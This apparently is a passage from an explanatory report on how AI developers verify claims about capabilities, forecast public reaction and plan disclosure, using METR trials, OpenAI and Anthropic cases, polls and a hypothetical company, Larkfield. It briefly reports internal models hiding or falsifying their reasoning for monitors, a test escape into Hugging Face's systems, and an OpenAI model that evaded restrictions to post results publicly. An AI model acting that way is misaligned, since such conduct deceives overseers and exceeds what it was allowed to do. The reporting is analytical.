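| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The September report showed notable growth since January in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. This growth would push the average up, but researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would probably push it down. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of easier work by giving its March and October agents the same saved assignments.

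Even the October figure is low beside some benchmark results. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but eight months later OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour assignments. The comparison is rough because the two organizations used different models and ways of estimating human time. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what agents can do at work. The gap between the two results does suggest that a developer should check a striking benchmark result against ordinary work before telling a profession that the model can do its job.

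OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power in one question and 40% of its headcount in another. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, a team willing to give up 40% of its staff must think the agents multiply its output by at least 1/0.6, or 1.67. The same calculation for computing power gives 1/0.7, or 1.43. Output usually grows less than proportionally when only one of these inputs grows, so the implied gains are probably smaller.

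The survey shows that researchers value the agents highly, but not that they are right to, and nobody actually had to give up a processor or a colleague. People who have rearranged their work around a tool would find three months without it disruptive even if it had barely raised their output. METR (2026) met similar problems in a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit from an employee's tools. It suggested asking employers instead, and removing some people's access so that the question is not hypothetical. OpenAI's question about team resources avoids the problem of employers receiving most of the benefit, but it is still hypothetical.

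Researchers' behaviour is harder to exaggerate than their opinions. The September report notes that attendance had fallen at the office hours several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them, apparently because researchers had found help elsewhere. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. Researchers do not pay for this themselves, so the figures are better evidence of how much they use the agents than of how much the agents are worth.

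Neither the task figures nor the survey measures how fast OpenAI's models are improving. Progress has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's version. The two versions use different benchmarks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

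### Feeling faster and being faster

The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a randomised trial by METR, using data from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed for several years to large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, so that it could compare the same people's work with and without the tools. Davison explains in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers recorded their screens and could use any AI tools they liked. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

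Before they started, the developers in METR's study expected AI to speed them up by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had sped them up by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At those rates, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developer would believe it had taken about 80.

The trial was small and the tools are now old, so its result is weak evidence about whether AI speeds people up today. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's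 speed.

By then METR no longer trusted the method. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks that AI speeds up most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven others away, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once. Developers who said in 2026 that AI made them faster were probably right, but METR considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

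The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. For example, someone might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week when the project hardly needed the chart. Respondents also guessed that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running a trial that found a slowdown. The trial involved different people and a different question, but the contrast is a reason to distrust memory. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

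Anthropic has published staff estimates of this kind for several models. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, in comments reposted by wunan, said that the median estimate among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 was a twofold gain, which he suspected was inflated. Redwood Research doubted the next large claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and suggested that Anthropic's leaders publish their own precise estimates or let a third party conduct the survey. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, users of the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the staff estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Over the previous year, the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

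According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence because staff had answered quick polls on Slack and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of problems including its sample size and framing.

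Both numbers can still be true. Suppose half of the time needed to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half is spent waiting for experiments to finish, which AI does not shorten. The whole process then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or 0.54, of the original time, so progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. A developer that told the public its researchers had become 12 times as productive would risk seriously misleading people about how fast AI is improving, even if every researcher had answered accurately.

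Counting output avoids relying on people's memory but requires other assumptions. Anthropic said its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

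### Testing whether models have ideas of their own

OpenAI's researchers also said who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Those working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

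This testimony is more useful than the survey about computing power because it concerns specific ideas that colleagues also remember. It also runs against OpenAI's interest in selling its agents as researchers, although scientists may have their own interest in keeping the credit.

Outside tests of slightly older models support the same conclusion. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol run research experiments without internet access. Some chose and carried out experiments much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The components of the winning runs all resembled published ones.

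*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about a Princeton team's study, describes a test with less clearly defined goals. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of resources and six days. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They also left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate.

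Prime Intellect, an AI company, let models run research experiments without internet access. It also saw no fundamentally new method, although some models chose and ran experiments much better than others. All these results came before OpenAI's researchers described working out ideas with Codex. One of them told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

### The Erdős announcement

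In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced a discovery that turned out to be a misunderstanding. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by another mathematician, Paul Erdős. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

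Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". When his site listed a problem as open, it meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The technology site The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and that OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

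Weil's announcement did badly on most of the tests a careful reader could apply. He was a manager describing work that others knew better, his claim made a product look good, and it came without comment from anyone who could say whether the solutions were new. Its one strength was that it was specific. Because Weil gave a number and named the collection, Bloom could correct him almost at once, which he could not have done if Weil had only called GPT-5 a brilliant mathematician.

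One of the researchers, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what GPT-5 had done but still wrote that it "found solutions". The phrase was literally accurate, but most readers took it to mean new proofs. Asking Bloom a short question before posting would have prevented the affair. OpenAI would still have had a true and useful story to tell, since the mathematician Terence Tao regarded literature searches of this kind as one of the most immediate uses of AI in mathematics.

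By April 2026 the claim had become true of later models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck said that ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal models had by then produced more than ten new solutions worthy of publication in journals. The original post remains wrong, because it described what GPT-5 had done in October 2025. But people who took the embarrassment as proof that models could not solve open problems were soon wrong too. After a developer retracts an exaggerated claim, the public may discount its next one even if it is accurate.

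### Alarm about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that internal models had become so powerful that many staff no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, who said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that the strongest models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

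Because the alarm came from so many sources, it is hard to dismiss as one disgruntled employee's opinion. The article establishes that serious disagreement existed, and other evidence supports several of its details. OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and ten days after the article, Anthropic published graphs showing an unreleased model well ahead of Fable 5.2. The escape into Hugging Face's systems in July had shown that unreleased models could get out of a test.

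Readers cannot tell from the article how common the fear is. Two dozen people could make up a large part of a small safety team but only a tiny part of two companies with thousands of staff. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Some of the sources may have been describing the same few incidents, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than their number suggests. The article also omits the models' names, a description of the tests and how often the models evaded control, so outsiders cannot tell whether "difficult to control" refers to one run in ten or one in a million.

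The sources are anonymous, so their interests are hard to judge. They could lose their jobs for speaking to a reporter, and a halt to releases could reduce the value of any shares they own, which counts in favour of their sincerity. But anonymous sources lose nothing if they are found to have exaggerated. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than humans would succeed in tricking them, but this is a forecast, and sincerity is not evidence that it is correct.

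Neither company disputed in its reply that it had much stronger models. A spokesperson for OpenAI said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Both companies described what they were doing about the danger but did not say how large it was. Readers would have learned more from test results that included the number of attempts than from either reply or from another dozen anonymous sources.

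### When staff were ahead and when they were misled

Anthropic's speedup is the clearest case of insiders noticing something before it appeared in public evidence. Mowshowitz points out that people with private information had been warning loudly that progress was accelerating, yet METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Scores from unreleased models, which outsiders had not seen, later supported the warnings.

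The staff were right about the direction of change, but their estimates of their own productivity were a poor guide to the company's pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more careful. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

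In a second case, from mathematics, Bubeck recalled in an April 2026 interview that at a conference about 18 months earlier, 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought larger language models could never solve open research problems. His recollection makes his own side look good, but his colleague Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at UCLA, described in more detail what had changed. Ryu had spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old optimization problem without solving it. With ChatGPT he solved it in 12 hours over three evenings, catching the model's errors and steering it towards promising ideas. He reported his earlier failure and his own contribution, and other mathematicians can check the proof.

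Ryu could see for himself what the model had done. The developers in METR's trial had to guess how long each task would have taken without AI, and they guessed wrong even though they had done every task themselves. Weil was wrong about whether anyone had solved the problems before, which he could not learn from using GPT-5. If an engineer at Larkfield reports that the model has discovered a new fault in a pump, the company can rely on the engineer's account of what happened on the screen, but it should ask the manufacturer whether the fault is new.

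## Forecasting how people will respond

Once Larkfield has confirmed that its model can break into infusion pumps, it has to predict what hospitals, manufacturers, regulators and attackers will do with the news. A wrong prediction can hurt patients. Hospitals lose time to prepare if the company stays silent because it expects panic, but they may switch off pumps that patients need if it announces the finding and wrongly expects calm.

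Developers can predict how people will respond to a new capability in several ways, all of which have gaps. Forecasters with good track records can estimate the probability of a specific event and compare release plans before the company chooses one. But they only answer the questions they are asked, so their forecasts will not include a response that nobody at the company has imagined.

Opinion polls measure how many people hold a view, provided the sample is random. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys and leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew Research Center got 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. Even a good poll doesn't measure what people will do, and a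 company cannot ask the public about a secret capability without revealing it.

User trials show how people behave with the model itself, and testers can report that it is slow, confusing or unpleasant. But a trial that lets people keep the old model while they try the new one can't show how they will feel when the company takes the old one away. The developer may also change the model after the trial ends.

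Larkfield could brief manufacturers and health officials in confidence and ask what they would do, which would also give them more time to prepare. But they have their own interests, and a manufacturer might threaten to sue over an eight-week deadline that it would actually accept. Every briefing also makes a leak more likely. Consulting the people affected can reveal practical problems, such as a software update taking a pump out of use for a day. Organised groups such as a nurses' union are much easier to consult than patients who use a pump at home. A later section describes a survey that asked mathematicians about responsible release in their field.

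Past launches show how people responded to a full-scale release covered by the press. But there have been few of them, and a developer has to decide which one resembles its own. They also don't help much in predicting which detail of a long system card journalists will pick out. The next section discusses this problem as it arose with the headlines about Claude Opus 4.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

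The clearest published case of a developer forecasting the response to a model is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, part of the technical report that accompanied GPT-4 in March 2023. It describes a worry that the release would intensify competition between developers. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner.

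OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong results in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and sale of access to GPT-4 would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI delayed the release by another six months or publicized it more quietly than GPT-3. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by raising demand for rival products in other countries.

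OpenAI published these findings on the day it released the model, so it had evidently decided against the extra six months. The launch wasn't especially quiet either. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4 the same day, and Microsoft announced that Bing was already using it. Anthropic released its first Claude model that day too, and Google released its chatbot Bard a week later. These releases look like the acceleration that OpenAI had worried about, but Google had announced Bard in February, so the race had begun before GPT-4 came out. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

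OpenAI also wrote that, judging from recent deployments, quiet communication had limited effect, particularly when a new capability is easy to use. A company that limits its own publicity still can't control what millions of users post. OpenAI did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI had introduced it less than four months earlier as a "research preview", built on a model that developers were already using, and it still became a worldwide sensation.

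The exercise is hard to learn from because OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters, their probabilities or the indicators they predicted. OpenAI called the approach still experimental. Any similar exercise published since by another developer or by OpenAI has attracted little notice, though companies may well run them in private.

### Turning a worry into a forecast

Suppose someone at Larkfield warns that "there will be a backlash". This is too vague to grade, because a few angry posts follow almost any launch. A more useful forecast would be that at least 10 of Larkfield's 200 hospital customers will suspend their contracts within 30 days of the announcement. If Larkfield makes the announcement on 1 March, it can check its records on 31 March to see whether the forecast was right.

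The security team estimates a 60% chance of this if Larkfield releases the model immediately, and 25% if it first gives manufacturers eight weeks to fix the faults. If suspensions on that scale would cost the company $20 million, waiting saves an expected $7 million (0.35 × $20 million), which Larkfield can compare with eight weeks of lost sales. This calculation covers only the company's losses. To prepare hospitals as well, Larkfield would need other forecasts, such as how many hospitals will have updated their pumps by the end of March.

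Larkfield decides to wait, and only four hospitals suspend their contracts. Larkfield can now grade the forecast with the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The security team, which gave a probability of 25%, scores (0.25 − 0)², or 0.0625. If ten hospitals had suspended their contracts, it would have scored (0.25 − 1)², or 0.5625. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

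A single good score may be luck, so Larkfield should ask about several events. The communications team has made its own forecasts for the delayed release.

| Event within 30 days | Security team | Communications team | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 hospitals suspend contracts | 25% | 5% | No |
| A health regulator issues a safety notice about the pumps | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| A manufacturer publicly disputes the findings | 40% | 20% | Yes |
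| Someone publishes a working attack | 10% | 10% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.13 | 0.29 | |

The communications team correctly expected few suspensions and did better than the security team on that question. But it badly underestimated the regulator and the manufacturers, and its average score is worse than if it had answered 50% to every question. Four events are too few to show which team is better, so Larkfield would have to continue the record over several launches.

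The 60% forecast for an immediate release cannot be scored, because Larkfield did not release the model immediately. Nor can anyone check whether GPT-4's forecasters were right about a further six-month delay, since that delay did not happen. Publishing forecasts before a launch could also change the result, since a hospital that reads about a 25% chance of mass suspensions may start to consider a suspension itself. Larkfield could avoid this by giving its forecasts to an outside evaluator before the launch and publishing them afterwards.

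### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and removed the option to use older models, including the popular GPT-4o. Altman held a question session on Reddit, which quickly filled with complaints, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Over the weekend, he said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. On 12 August, he announced its return to ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

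Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Users particularly objected to GPT-5's colder manner. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman later said OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch.

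There was a precedent less than two weeks earlier, when people held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3, complete with a ritual to resurrect it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that the funeral now looks like a preview of what AI companies should expect. This is easier to see in hindsight, because a gathering of enthusiasts may well not have been representative of OpenAI's paying customers. OpenAI could have run a more reliable test by taking GPT-4o away from a random group of subscribers for two weeks and counting how many cancelled. It could also have asked forecasters how likely it was to restore GPT-4o within 14 days. Even if their estimate was low, asking would have made somebody at the company consider the possibility.

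GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar problem in November 2026, although this time people disliked using the new model rather than missing an old one. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported on launch day, 17 November, that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Early testers found that it got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

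Late changes are a weakness of user trials, but they probably do not explain all of the complaints. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that feedback was still mostly negative after release. He described a model that could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble identifying what its user wanted. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

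The news reached investors on 4 December. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. The Journal's sources blamed much of the shortfall on GPT-6.2's slow start. They also said growth had stalled since the end of September, but GPT-6.2 was not released until 17 November, so it cannot have caused the first seven weeks of the stall. OpenAI replied that revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, but growth could still have stalled in the fourth.

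### Share prices after capability news

Share prices are hard to forecast, even though investors can respond within hours and their reaction can be measured exactly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not fall sharply until 27 January, when they dropped about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek had published the low training cost of R1's underlying model a month before the fall. A forecaster who correctly predicted alarm about cheap Chinese AI could still have got the date wrong by weeks. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, as companies went on buying more chips.

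Share prices fell several times after Anthropic releases in 2026. On 12 January the company launched Claude Cowork, which can turn screenshots into a spreadsheet or notes into a draft report. That week shares in the tax software company Intuit fell 16%, and Adobe and Salesforce each fell more than 11%, according to The Straits Times' *‘No reasons to own’* (2026). But software shares had also fallen in 2025, so the launch added to a fear investors already had. Anthropic had called the tool a research preview, the same modest label OpenAI gave ChatGPT.

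Restricting access to a model does not necessarily calm investors either. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to only around 40 large companies because it might expose hidden security flaws. CNA's *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* reported that an index of American software companies fell 2.6% on 9 April. Shares in four cybersecurity companies, including Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, fell between 4.9% and 6.5%. Shares in a fifth, Zscaler, fell 8.8%, though a brokerage downgrade may explain the larger drop. Fears about a fragile truce between the United States and Iran also affected the market.

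Other news often makes it hard to isolate a release's effect on share prices. StockStory's *Amplitude, Atlassian, and Guidewire Software Stocks Trade Down* (2026), a brief market note, attributes falls on 9 June to the release of Claude Fable 5, but also mentions an American military helicopter that had gone down near Oman. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. Nvidia's shares fell from $173.73 to as low as $125, then rose 30% on the day he returned, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026). A comparison of AI share prices before and after GPT-6.2's launch would mostly have measured the reaction to the news about Huang.

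A developer can remove part of this noise by comparing the affected companies with the rest of the market. If a pump manufacturer's shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 2%, and the two normally move together, the market's fall leaves about 4 percentage points unexplained. The comparison accounts for wars and interest rates, but not for a resignation or a brokerage's downgrade that affects the same companies on the same day.

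### Why general opinion predicts little about one release

Americans' general attitude to AI is well documented and mostly negative. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys he compared. In one of them, by Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

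These attitudes barely change from one release to the next. Pew Research Center found in February, before the releases of Claude Mythos, Fable 5 and Astra, that 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May and got 71%. The difference probably reflects wording and sampling more than a change in opinion. For example, Pew reported 16% as not sure, and Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one.

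A better comparison uses the same pollster and question. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By September, after an AI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced that Astra might be critically dangerous, the figure was 53%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this little changed. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, with a margin of error of at least 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Such a stable attitude cannot explain why only some launches cause an outcry.

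Public opinion of AI does not predict whether people will use a model either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily, although more adults expected AI to harm society than to help it. In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The pattern also holds between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

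Opinion also depends on what the AI is for. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports an Annenberg survey in which 17% of respondents expected AI to be good for the United States overall, 19% for the economy, and 57% for medical research. The public might therefore respond more favorably to a Larkfield model that finds new drugs than to one that replaces hospital clerks, even if both came from the same training run.

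Mentioning a specific cost can change answers further. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would raise monthly prices by $50. The poll was about data centers, so it is only indirect evidence about new capabilities, but it suggests that developers should ask about specific consequences.

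Larkfield could forecast public reaction with a survey experiment. It would show a random half of its respondents a short article about an imaginary company whose AI finds faults in medical devices, show the other half an unrelated article, and then ask everyone whether they would trust a hospital that used AI. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could be chance. The experiment would only measure what people think just after reading one article, not what they think after a week of headlines and discussions with family.

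General polls are more useful for deciding who should deliver the news. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards. Larkfield should expect its own reassurances to persuade few people, so it should ask the manufacturers or a regulator to confirm that the repairs work. It should also expect its announcement to confirm an existing fear, since 73% in the Ipsos poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

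### Measured progress and what people can try

Many people argue that developers misjudge public responses because people react to what they can try themselves rather than to measured improvements in capability. ChatGPT is the best evidence, because most people noticed the technology only when OpenAI offered it through a free chat page. Similarly, Nvidia's shares fell sharply just after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

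The argument also helps explain how GPT-5 could disappoint people while progress continued. Recent models have improved most on long or difficult tasks, so someone who asks for a recipe or a birthday message will hardly notice the improvement, but may notice at once if the model has become less friendly. These impressions can influence policy. Some commentators worried that GPT-5's launch had led officials, including the White House's AI adviser David Sacks, to conclude that progress was slowing. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising since the launch.

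People can react to AI they have never used. In April, investors sold cybersecurity shares over a model that almost none of them could use. In September, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Trying a model also does not seem to be enough to change general opinion, since Quinnipiac's figures moved only two points despite the wide release of Fable 5 in June and Astra in September.

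The argument therefore applies best to users, who can compare a new model with the one they had the day before. Investors try to predict what a company's customers will do next year, so a credible report can be enough for them to react. General attitudes toward AI change over years. When Pew first asked in 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited as were more excited than concerned. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one.

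Larkfield can plan for these differences. A ward manager may ignore a benchmark score but take the danger seriously after watching the model stop a pump in a demonstration. The pump manufacturer's investors will probably start selling their shares when they read the announcement, so the manufacturer needs its answer ready by then.

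## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and when

Once Larkfield has confirmed what its model can do and forecast how people will respond, it has to decide what to disclose, to whom and when.

A developer can disclose as little as a model's existence. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI first named Astra in the summer of 2026, in the third paragraph of a blog post about mathematics. A developer can also disclose the model's test scores, its outputs (such as proofs or software flaws it has found), its failures, or the methods used to build it. The developer can tell a government, outside evaluators, the firms that the capability affects, specialists or everyone, and can do so before or during training, before release, at release or after an incident.

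Suppose Larkfield expected its new model to break into 3 or 4 of the company's 20 test pumps, but the model broke into 9. Larkfield might draw up this plan.

| Content | Audience | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model is about to enter training | Government | Before training |
| The model broke into 9 of 20 test pumps | Outside evaluators and the health regulator | Once Larkfield has confirmed the result |
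| The faults it found | The pumps' manufacturers | The same day |
| Which pumps need an update, without details of the faults | Hospitals | When the repairs are ready, about eight weeks later |
| The score, the number of failed attempts and any rules the model broke | Everyone | At release |
| How Larkfield trained the model | Nobody outside the company | Not planned |

Manufacturers get the faults early because only they can repair them. Hospitals get a list of pumps once there is an update to install.

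Larkfield cannot take back information it has disclosed, though it can widen the audience later. OpenAI faced this problem when an internal model devised a better way to train small language models. The model was told to share results only on the company's Slack, but it got around the test's restrictions and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the posting. But according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited the method, including one from a model made by Anthropic.

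### The case for telling people before training

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" and to be open about how they did so, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what they could disclose before a training run begins. These include the run's dates, the computing power it will use, a description of the data, the expected capabilities, and whether these will approach a danger threshold. The list also covers the data centre, its security, the plan for monitoring the model during training, and who will test the model and for how long.

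Belfield first argues that advance notice gives governments time to prepare. They used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's blog post, so they had to respond in a hurry and might overreact. With advance notice, evaluators can reserve staff, and cybersecurity agencies, police, schools and retraining services can start planning.

His second argument is that the items on the list can be checked against one another. Expected capability should roughly match the amount of computation and data, and the computation should match the hardware and the dates:

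computation = processors × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

If Larkfield plans to run 10,000 processors for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of capacity, it will perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. If it declared only a tenth of that, an official could ask why it had booked 90 days for a job that needs nine, though there might be an innocent explanation.

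Belfield also expects early statements to make companies more accountable. If Larkfield promises an outside laboratory six weeks of testing but then gives it ten days, anyone who read the promise can see that Larkfield broke it.

Notice before training is limited because the developer does not yet know what the model will do. Belfield accepts that surprises happen during training, so he wants companies to explain how they will watch for them. Larkfield could have warned officials that a stronger model was coming, but not that infusion pumps would be the problem. Early notice is therefore most useful to evaluators and agencies that need to reserve people and money, and less useful to a hospital.

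Companies may complain about the paperwork. Belfield replies that they already have nearly all of this information, because nobody starts such an expensive run without planning it, and that writing it up would add a small fraction to the run's cost. This is convincing for dates and computing power, but less so for expected capabilities, since forecasting those carefully takes considerable work.

### Attackers, rivals and false alarms

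A more serious objection is that disclosure can create an information hazard, which is true information that could help someone do harm. Attackers learn where to look even from an announcement without technical details.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that an attacker finds the pump faults unaided, and a public announcement would raise this to 5%. If the manufacturers need eight weeks to repair the faults, the chance that an attacker finds them first is 8% if Larkfield tells only the manufacturers (1 − 0.99^8) and 34% if it tells everyone (1 − 0.95^8). Publicity might make the manufacturers work faster, but they would have to finish in about 11 days for a public announcement to be as safe as telling them privately.

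This argument is more about whom to tell, and in how much detail, than about staying silent. Belfield suggests telling the public only that a company's security meets its commitments, and giving the government the details. OpenAI took a similar approach after the Hugging Face incident. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, but did not name the product while that company worked on a fix. It named the product a week later. The calculation also leaves out what hospitals could do to protect themselves. If most of them could disconnect their pumps from the network within a day, Larkfield would have a much stronger case for telling them early.

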